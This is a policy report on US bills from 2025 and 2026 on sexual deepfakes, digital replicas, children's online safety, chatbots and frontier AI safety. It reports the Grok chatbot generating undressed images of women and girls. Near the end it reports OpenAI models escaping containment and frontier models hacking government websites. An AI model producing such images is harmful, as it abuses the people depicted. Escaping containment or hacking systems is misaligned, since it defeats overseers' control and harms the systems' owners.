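Durbin reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act as S. 1837 on 21 May 2025, two days after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee that day and no further action for almost eight months.

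By then Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and available to X users, was complying with users' requests to undress women and underage girls in photographs. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) describes a widening uproar over a flood of such images on X. Durbin told the Senate that X had still not stopped Grok from making them after the press reported the problem. He also described a wider trend, saying that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had counted about 5,000 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in 2023 and more than 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

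According to the Congressional Record (2026), Durbin spoke for roughly 1,500 words, or about ten minutes, on 13 January 2026 and then asked the Senate to discharge the committee and take up the bill. The clerk read the title, nobody objected, and the bill passed without any other senator speaking.

IBTimes UK's *Deepfake Lawsuit Rights Strengthened as US Senate Passes Durbin's 'DEFIANCE Act'* calls this a live request. Durbin did say he hoped the request would succeed, as if the outcome were open. But party leaders may already have hotlined the bill and heard no objection, which the official record would not show. Either way, the scandal had made objecting politically riskier. Lummis's argument about platform liability would have sounded like a defence of X that week, and neither she nor anyone else repeated it.

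### What the Senate did not discuss

The Senate passed S. 1837 exactly as Durbin had introduced it, with no markup. That left open at least two questions about Grok, which had prompted the Senate to take up the bill.

It is unclear whether the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue X or xAI. Durbin said in January 2026 that the companies would be liable if they behaved recklessly, although he had said of the 2024 version that platforms faced no liability. The bill allows suits against "any person" who knowingly produces or discloses a forgery, and does not mention platforms. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from most suits over what their users post. The bill leaves other federal laws in force, so X would probably be protected when it hosts a user's image. It is much less clear that Section 230 protects a company from suits over images its own chatbot makes, as Grok does. A victim would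 still have to show that xAI "knowingly" produced a forgery that a user had requested and software had generated.

The bill would also not cover some of the pictures that Durbin described. He warned about software that shows women in lingerie, but the 2022 law that the bill amends defines an intimate image by nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, so a fake of someone in underwear would normally not qualify.

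On the Senate floor, Durbin mistakenly said that the House had already passed its version, and nobody corrected him before the Senate passed the bill. None of this weakens the bill against its main targets. A user who asks for a fake nude of a classmate would clearly be liable, as would anyone who then posts it.

### Ten months at the House desk

S. 1837 was still held at the House desk on 2 December 2026, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a website that tracks members' positions. No committee has to act on it, so the decision rests with the Speaker, Mike Johnson of Louisiana. He could allow a motion to suspend the rules and pass the bill unchanged, which would send it to the President. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, controls only the separate House version. Members can force a vote against the leadership's wishes with a discharge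 petition, but that takes 218 signatures, and the House version had nearly 60 cosponsors in July.

On 22 January the leaders of the House version, New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Florida Republican Laurel Lee, held a press conference with Paris Hilton, a television personality who has campaigned for the bill. They said that talks with the House leadership were making progress, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

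By July the talks had produced no vote. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill* (2026) cites a Politico report in which four people working closely on the bill said Republican leaders did not want to hand a victory to Ocasio-Cortez, who had not ruled out running for president in 2028. Ocasio-Cortez gave the same explanation for the delay in an interview, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026). Jordan called the bill "very important" but confirmed that his committee had no action planned.

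The four people are anonymous, and they have a motive to embarrass the leadership because they want the bill to pass. But Lee, a Republican, said on the record that such a consideration should not block a vote. She probably would not have said that if she thought the story was baseless. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reported that Republicans appeared to support the bill. The explanation also fits the contrast with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which spent ten weeks at the same desk. That act had a Republican lead sponsor in each chamber, and the First Lady campaigned for it. The DEFIANCE Act's lead sponsors are both Democrats.

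Semblen, a small website that sorts members of Congress by their public statements, found eight in favour of the bill, none against and 525 with no stated position. It may have missed some statements. Still, with so few positions on record, the Senate's two approvals put little pressure on House members.

Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November and said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*). OpenAI became the first AI company to endorse the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*), but the House still did not vote on it.

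The DEFIANCE Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the House passes it first. Democrats won an estimated 83-seat majority in November, according to Raw Story's *'Oh my God!' AOC astounded as GOP signals it's learned nothing* (2026), so the reported reason for the delay should disappear in the next Congress. But the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill without Durbin, who is retiring, and get it through the Senate unanimously a third time.

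### A property right in one's own voice and face

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would cover far more than sexual images. It would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas (realistic computer-generated copies) of their voice and visual likeness. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, gives the example of a fake song by Drake and The Weeknd. People could sue those who distributed such a copy without permission. They could also license the right, so a singer could authorise a record label to make new recordings in their voice.

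The NO FAKES Act would make protection against unauthorised replicas an intellectual property right (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Section 230 does not shield platforms from federal intellectual property claims, so a platform that could ignore a complaint about defamation in a user's post could not safely ignore one about an unauthorised replica.

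### Three years of drafts

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, the home of the country music industry, lead the NO FAKES Act in the Senate. Klobuchar and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, have sponsored it with them. They published a discussion draft in 2023 and introduced a formal bill in the summer of 2024 (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals’ Voices and Likenesses*, 2024). A new version followed in April 2025, and the fourth version, S. 4591, came on 20 May 2026 (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

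The rules for platforms changed most. The 2023 draft made anyone who distributed a replica liable if they knew it was unauthorised, but it included no procedure for notifying platforms and no way for them to protect themselves. The 2024 bill added notice and takedown, which let a platform avoid liability by promptly removing a replica that someone reported. The 2025 version also required platforms to find matching copies with digital fingerprints, codes computed from a file. YouTube endorsed that version. It already ran a similar matching system for copyrighted material, so the new duty would cost it much less than it would cost a small competitor.

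The 2026 version still bases platforms' liability on what they know. According to S&P Global (2026), a platform would be liable for hosting a replica if it knew that the person depicted had not consented. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts the maximum liability at $750,000 per work and says that platforms would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to requests.

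Performers and studios argued instead over how long a licence should last. A studio gains from owning a performer's digital double indefinitely, while an actor at the start of a career may sign away more than they realise. The 2024 bill limited licences to ten years for adults and five for minors. Studios also make films about real people, and the sponsors exempted documentary and biographical works from the start, along with news, commentary, satire and parody.

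The drafts show what changed but not who asked for each change or what they gave up for it. The list of supporters is better evidence that a bargain took place. By June 2026 the NO FAKES Act had the backing of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, S&P Global reports. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the RIAA, the record labels' trade association, says the White House's framework for AI legislation also supports the bill. The industry backers own, perform or host content. People who make parodies have no comparably influential trade association, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which often defends them, opposed the 2025 version because it would require filtering.

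### Unanimous in committee, blocked on the floor

On 21 May 2025, a Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on deepfakes that focused on passing the bill (Lima-Strong, 2025). The full committee approved S. 4591 unanimously on 18 June 2026, 29 days after its introduction. According to Cogent Strategies, Republicans Lee, Cruz and Eric Schmitt of Missouri raised First Amendment concerns at the markup, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, pointed to the burden on platforms.

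Senators often vote for a bill in committee despite doubts about it, because that lets the bill advance and they can still seek changes or object later. Three of the senators in the unanimous committee vote had doubts, so the vote was a weaker sign of support than it looked.

On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that he asked whether the bill could reach AI-generated images and videos like those President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion. He told Blackburn he was happy to work with her, "but at least as of now, I object". Blackburn answered that the bill was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline and did not threaten free speech. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related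 bill there is", citing its hearings, markups and technical review.

The exemption for satire would probably protect The Onion in court, but a platform that receives a notice must first decide whether a video is satire. As under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deleting the video is the safe choice, but here the most a platform could pay for wrongly keeping it is about 14 times as high. More political speech is also at risk, because realistic imitations of politicians and celebrities are often political speech, while intimate images seldom are. Cruz's concern is therefore serious, though it is odd coming from the main sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal duty has no exemption for satire.

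Cruz's objection may not have been only about speech. He and Blackburn had been at odds over AI since 2025, when their deal on preempting state AI laws collapsed. Raw Story reported that in the summer of 2026 he told Trump that a larger package combining the NO FAKES Act with preemption and children's online safety could not pass the Senate. Outsiders can't tell how much this history influenced him. But he had voiced the same doubts about speech at the markup, before the floor dispute, which supports taking his stated reason at face value.

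The objection left the bill waiting for Senate floor action, and it too will expire with this Congress unless both chambers pass it first.

### More scrutiny, less progress

| Measure | DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) | NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) |
|---|---|---|
| Days from introduction | 237 to Senate passage | 29 to committee approval |
| Earlier versions | At least one, which the Senate passed in 2024 | A 2023 draft and bills in 2024 and 2025 |
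| Hearings | None in the bill's list of actions | At least one, in May 2025, on the previous version |
| Markups | None | One, in June 2026 |
| Floor debate before the outcome | One speech of about ten minutes | A short exchange over Cruz's objection |
| Recorded floor votes | None | None |
| Who stopped it | The House leadership | One senator |

The DEFIANCE Act got further than the NO FAKES Act despite receiving far less scrutiny, partly because of whom it targets. It mainly threatens individuals who make or spread sexual deepfakes, and they have no lobbyists. Its sponsors had little to negotiate once they had dealt with fears about platforms, and the Grok scandal made the remaining doubts hard to voice. The NO FAKES Act imposes costs on some of the largest companies in the country and affects lawful speech, so its sponsors had to bargain for years before a committee would approve it.

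That bargaining did not prevent Cruz from objecting to the bill, and it may make his objection harder to satisfy. A broader exemption for satire or a lower maximum penalty might win him over. But studios, labels, performers and platforms have each accepted the current terms as part of a package, so a change that satisfies him could lose the bill a supporter it needs.

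## Children's online safety and chatbot bills: popular causes that still stall

Protecting children online is a popular cause in both parties. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has 75 Senate cosponsors, and in April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. Bereaved parents campaign for these bills, much as Elliston Berry campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, a month before this Congress ends.

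### A duty of care and 91 votes for it

KOSA would require social media, online video games, messaging apps and video-streaming services to take reasonable measures to prevent and reduce certain harms to users under 17. These include suicide, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, bullying, substance abuse and addictive design, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). Platforms would also have to give minors the most protective settings by default.

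The central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms, but it doesn't list the steps. A platform would have to work out which of its features contribute to the harms, and enforcers would judge afterwards whether the platform had done enough. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) gives endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations as examples of these features.

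In 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to pass KOSA by unanimous consent. Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids' Bill* (2024) reported that July that Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, were blocking the move. A Wyden aide described "productive conversations" about the text, but Wyden kept his hold. Paul complained of censorship and said Schumer could bring the bill to the floor.

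Schumer did. The Senate used an unrelated measure as the vehicle for KOSA, so Paul's main speech against it appears in the Congressional Record under the title *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). Paul accepted that its authors "genuinely want to protect children" but called a duty to reduce harms such as anxiety unprecedented and predicted unintended consequences. On 25 July the Senate voted 86 to 1 for cloture, with Paul casting the only vote against, according to the Congressional Record. Five days later it passed KOSA 91 to 3, together with a children's privacy bill called COPPA 2.0, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Passes Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2024).

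Most bills with a hold stall for lack of floor time, but the Senate majority leader was willing to give KOSA that time. The bill then died in the House without a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the principle but worried that the bill could restrict speech too broadly. The lopsided Senate vote did not ease that worry or set a deadline for the House.

### The House version

Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, reintroduced KOSA in May 2025 as S. 1748. By December it had 69 cosponsors, nine more than the 60 votes needed for cloture. Blackburn called this a veto-proof majority in a speech (*Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA*, 2025). The bill still hadn't had a vote in committee or on the floor.

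The House started from a different text, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which its Energy and Commerce Committee approved on a party-line vote in March 2026. The package combined 12 bills, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Another, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require chatbot providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system, advise children to take a break after three hours, and stop chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists (Axios, *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*).

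In June, Guthrie and Pallone, who lead the two parties on the committee, agreed on a compromise that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed it 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules on 29 June. Suspension requires a two-thirds majority, which was 256 of the 384 votes cast, so the bill would have failed if 12 supporters had switched sides, an unusually narrow margin for a suspension vote.

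The KIDS Act would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol. Other users cause most of these harms, and many are already crimes. KOSA also covers depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which a platform can worsen even if every user obeys the law. Parts of the two bills share a name, but the bills differ on whether a company is responsible for the effects of its own product.

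Blumenthal called the compromise "dead in the Senate" a week before the House voted (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). After the vote, he and Blackburn said in a joint statement that dropping the duty of care would preserve the status quo (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 1748 by voice vote. Ted Cruz, its chairman, said he would seek passage on the floor and keep negotiating with the House (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

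Time was already short. On 21 July, Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 remaining days on which both chambers would be working. Blackburn had also put KOSA into her package with the NO FAKES Act, but a White House meeting on 20 July ended without President Trump's endorsement. The committee's vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor, but lawmakers still had to work out their differences with the House (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). No floor vote has been reported since.

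### Three bills on chatbots

KOSA was written mainly for social media, but chatbots have since become a separate concern. In a Common Sense Media survey, 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, and a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Several families have sued AI companies over suicides, including that of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot on Character.ai.

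Senators responded with several bills. Three of them show how differently Congress can treat the same problem.

| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Ted Cruz (R), Brian Schatz (D) | John Curtis (R), Adam Schiff (D) |
| Introduced | October 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Who must comply | Chatbot providers; the ban applies to "AI companions" | Chatbot providers, except for uses such as customer service and education | Chatbot providers whose products children use |
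| Main approach | Ban and criminal penalties | Parental control | Risk assessments and audits |
| Progress | Judiciary Committee, 22 to 0, 30 April 2026 | Commerce Committee, voice vote, 5 August 2026 | Sent to the Commerce Committee, which put parts of it into other bills |

The GUARD Act is the strictest of the three. It would bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions and make every chatbot disclose that it is neither a human nor a licensed professional. Companies would commit a crime if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or others, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). K-12 Dive reports a maximum penalty of $100,000 per offence and says the bill would require all chatbot users, including adults, to verify their age.

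Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act in the same week that the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act. The CHATBOT Act would require providers to offer "family accounts" for children under 13 that let parents read chat logs and set time limits. It would also limit addictive features and ban targeted advertising to minors. Cruz's committee amended the bill before approving it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz said the amended version would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account. Providers would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from encouraging suicidal thoughts, refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify parents whose accounts are linked.

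The SAFE KIDS Act came last and would regulate companies' internal processes most heavily. Providers would have to assess the risks and add safeguards before offering a chatbot to children, then pay for an independent safety audit every year and publish a summary. The bill would also ban advertising to children and stop chatbots from mimicking emotion in ways that isolate children or make them dependent, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

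The Commerce Committee also approved two narrower AI bills in August. The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit how long chatbots can remember what minors tell them. The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would order a study of AI toys and a plan from two federal agencies. Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced another bill on companion chatbots in late July, News 12 reported in *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

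### Who asked for unanimous consent

Of these bills, only KOSA is known to have met an objection, in 2024. There is no public report of anyone requesting unanimous consent for any of the three chatbot bills, so nobody has had to object to them.

Hawley came closest when, after the 22 to 0 vote, he demanded that John Thune, the majority leader, bring the GUARD Act to the floor at once and threatened to force the issue, Fox News reported. A live request, the obvious way to do that, would probably have failed, because two senators who had just voted for the bill had already expressed doubts. Cruz said at the markup that it "still needs some revisions". Alex Padilla, the California Democrat, said questions remained about the privacy and security risks of age verification, according to the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026). Five months later, Cruz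 blocked the NO FAKES Act on the floor after voting for it in committee.

Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the industry for a "consistent pattern" of stopping child-safety bills on the floor. Neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act had industry support, and Hawley complained of intense last-minute lobbying. But lobbying rarely leaves a public record, and Padilla and Cruz both gave reasons that privacy and civil-liberties groups share. Durbin may be right that the industry benefits from the delay, but it may not be the only cause.

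| Measure | KOSA | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Days from introduction | 448 to committee approval of S. 1748 | 184 to committee approval |
| Earlier versions | At least one, which the Senate passed in 2024 | None |
| Hearings | Dozens on online safety over the years, by Blumenthal's account | One on chatbots, in September 2025, before the bill existed |
| Markups | Senate Commerce Committee in August 2026; House committee in March 2026, on its own version | Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 |
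| Floor debate | Several days in the Senate in 2024; up to 40 minutes in the House in 2026, on its own version | None |
| Recorded floor votes | Senate in 2024: 86 to 1 and 91 to 3; House in 2026: 267 to 117, on its own version | None |
| Who stopped it | Wyden and Paul delayed it in 2024; the House then let it expire | Nobody on record; the majority leader has not scheduled it |

KOSA has had more floor time than any other bill covered so far, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Blumenthal's remark about hearings comes from his speech on the day the Senate passed KOSA, in the Congressional Record's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). The GUARD Act was examined less than its unanimous committee vote suggests. Parents and experts at the September hearing could describe the harm, but they could not criticise the bill's definition of a companion, which critics now attack, because nobody had written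 it yet.

### Age checks and free speech

A company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children. The GUARD Act would explicitly require every user to verify their age, possibly with government ID. Privacy advocates warn that the resulting records would attract hackers. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, argues that age verification violates users' right to access speech.

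The ban raises another constitutional problem. The bill defines an AI companion partly by whether it simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Maddie Daly told the Miami Herald that this definition could include an airline's customer-service bot that responds with sympathy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, expects courts to reject the ban because it restricts access to so much speech. ITIF also objects that parents could not let their own children use a companion (ITIF, *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, 2026).

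Hawley calls the GUARD Act "very modest" and says companies could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Supporters of age checks can also cite a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. That decision helps the GUARD Act only a little, because states may already keep pornography from minors, while most of what a chatbot produces is lawful speech for people of any age.

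Even age checks for pornography remain contested. On 5 August the Commerce Committee split 15 to 13 along party lines on the SCREEN Act, which would require these checks nationwide. Too few senators were in the room for the vote to count, so the committee has to vote again.

A bill that doesn't require age verification can still lead companies to adopt it. The KIDS Act has no explicit requirement, but it makes platforms protect anyone they "know" is a minor. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that companies would start asking for driver's licences or scanning faces rather than wait for a lawsuit to find out what they should have known. The CHATBOT Act doesn't require age verification either, The Daily Signal reports, but a provider that needs a parent's consent for teenagers' accounts must somehow tell teenagers from adults. Children can lie if the law lets the provider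 rely on a birth date typed by the user, and otherwise the provider will end up checking everyone.

Committee staff told Axios that they wanted the CHATBOT Act to survive the First Amendment challenges that have defeated many state laws on children's online safety (*Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*). The best argument that it could is that it relies on parents, since giving parents a tool interferes with less speech than overriding their choice.

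### Who decides what counts as harm

Free-speech groups make a broader argument against KOSA's duty of care. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors and make platforms responsible for preventing its effects. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote two of the rival children's bills, warned in the *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that the act could be used against LGBTQ+ young people, especially by the current Federal Trade Commission.

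Inserra and Markey would disagree about which speech is at risk, but both object to letting an enforcer define "reasonable" steps, and their objections remain whichever party is in power.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, answers that platforms would only have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, says that without that requirement the industry has no duty to design its products safely, even when its own documents show that they contribute to harm. Companies that make cars or toys do have that duty, which makes her argument a strong one.

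The supporters' case is strongest for features such as endless scrolling or notifications at night, which a platform can change without affecting what anyone says. It is weaker for recommendations, where the objection has real force. A platform worried about eating disorders would probably show teenagers less about dieting, and most of that material is lawful and some of it is useful.

The House compromise goes partway toward a middle ground. It would require platforms to provide controls that limit design features encouraging compulsive use, a specific requirement that a court can check. Free-speech groups still opposed it. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* (2026), India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation calls the package an attempt to control web browsing and private messaging. Blackburn and Blumenthal think it does too little, so a sponsor who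 moves toward one camp loses votes in the other.

### State laws and lawsuits

Many states have already acted. California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires providers to disclose that people are talking to AI, watch for suicidal thoughts in users and filter sexual content when the user is a minor. Washington State has enacted similar rules. PYMNTS cites a count of 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and related uses of AI in 49 states and the District of Columbia since 2025.

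Companies would prefer one national standard, and even Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, said national consistency would be better. Opponents of preemption fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. In March Pallone accused House Republicans of "handing Big Tech a giant gift" by abandoning earlier preemption terms. He supported the June version because it set minimum standards that states could exceed, including with their own duty of care. The deal also left out preemption of state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. The CHATBOT Act would override state laws that conflict with it but would let states protect children under 13 from chatbots.

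Leary raises a similar worry about lawsuits, arguing that the House bill would shield social media companies already being sued over harm to children. If Congress considered a duty of care and left it out, a company could tell a judge that it owes none. Pallone's promise that states can write their own duty of care only partly answers her, because it wouldn't help families in states without such a law.

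The Senate committee faced the same choice with the Youth AI Privacy Act. Markey's original bill included a private right of action, which would have let people sue companies directly. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed it. EPIC, a privacy group, still welcomed the bill, though it had lost the remedy that companies tend to fear most. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed the bill anyway, along with KOSA and the CHATBOT Act, calling them vague federal mandates.

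### One group of victims, a whole industry

All of these bills protect children, but they impose much wider duties than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Under that law, a platform acts when someone reports a particular image. KOSA would require a platform to examine its whole design before anyone complains. The GUARD Act would require a chatbot company to check every customer's age to keep minors out. Andrew Zack of the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, called the TAKE IT DOWN Act "targeted and narrow and specific" and warned that packages covering many harms would run into free-speech problems.

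COPPA 2.0 is a closer comparison because it also protects minors and binds a whole industry. It would ban targeted advertising to minors and give families what Markey calls an "eraser button" for their data (The Washington Times, 2026). The Senate passed it in 2024 in the same package as KOSA. On 5 March 2026 Markey asked for unanimous consent to pass COPPA 2.0 on its own, and nobody objected (Senator Edward Markey's office, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage*, 2026).

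The two bills had been put to a single vote, concerned the same victims and covered many of the same companies. COPPA 2.0 updates a 1998 privacy law with rules that a company can check its compliance against, while KOSA creates an open-ended duty. One pair of bills is weak evidence, and the House has not passed the Senate's COPPA 2.0 either. But the comparison suggests that senators will let a bill that regulates an entire industry pass without debate if each company can tell in advance what the bill requires.

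The Commerce Committee treated the SAFE KIDS Act similarly. Senator John Curtis's office listed the provisions that survived in other bills, including regular reminders that a chatbot is not a person, a ban on helping a minor plan suicide, a ban on advertising to children, and protection for employees who report violations. The list omits the bill's pre-release risk assessments and yearly independent audits, the parts that most resemble what broad safety bills require of frontier developers.

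## The AI Risk Management and Security Act: a broad safety bill stopped by one objection

On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The broad safety bill would have required developers of frontier models to write safety plans, report incidents and let a federal board examine new models before release. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the bill did not pass. He had been negotiating his own AI safety bill with a Democrat, and those talks had just stalled.

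### Why Congress took up frontier AI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped containment (Representative Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The company called the incident "unprecedented" (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). By the end of September AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked other systems, including government websites (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

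People who build AI were also warning about its risks. A researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, resigned over safety concerns. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) describes such resignations and calls from prominent figures in the field for stronger government oversight. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to respond.

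Existing federal checks on new models were voluntary. Developers could decline the pre-release reviews of frontier models set up by Executive Order 14409. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration that its oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

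In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans supported safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban.

Trump called the talk of catastrophe a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

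Trump's point about existing powers has some merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices and state injury law could be used to hold AI companies accountable. But he said some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and he urged Congress to make developers liable for harm even when they were not at fault. Existing laws also mostly apply after harm has occurred, while Warner wanted someone to examine a model before its release.

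### The competing proposals

By mid-September, several members had bills of their own. None had a critical mass of support, Roll Call found. Besides Warner's, the main ones were:

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What developers would have to do | Who would oversee them | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce draft | Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D), John Thune (R) | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Commerce Department | No sign of an introduced bill |
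| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Take part in a federal testing programme | Energy Department | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill, in the House | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | No floor vote reported |
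| AI Kill Switch Act, in the House | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Report incidents and be able to slow or shut down their models | Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown | No floor vote reported |
| Kill switch bill, in the Senate | John Kennedy (R) | Maintain a kill switch | The companies themselves | No passage reported |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill was the oldest of these proposals in the Senate. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control or weaponisation by a foreign adversary, but also for "a significant erosion of civil liberties" and harm to labour markets. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to *S. 2938* on Legisletter, a website that tracks bills. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around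 it". He and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the bill was in Cruz's committee, and only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September for a bill that would require an AI kill switch controlled by the companies rather than the government. He told Semafor that he wasn't sure whether anyone would object, but that a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Senators who spoke to The Next Web did not expect progress on his bill, Hawley's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch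 bill on Wednesday*).

The Commerce draft had the best prospects because its negotiators included the chairman, who could schedule a markup, and the majority leader, who could give the bill floor time. It built on an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the draft the following week.

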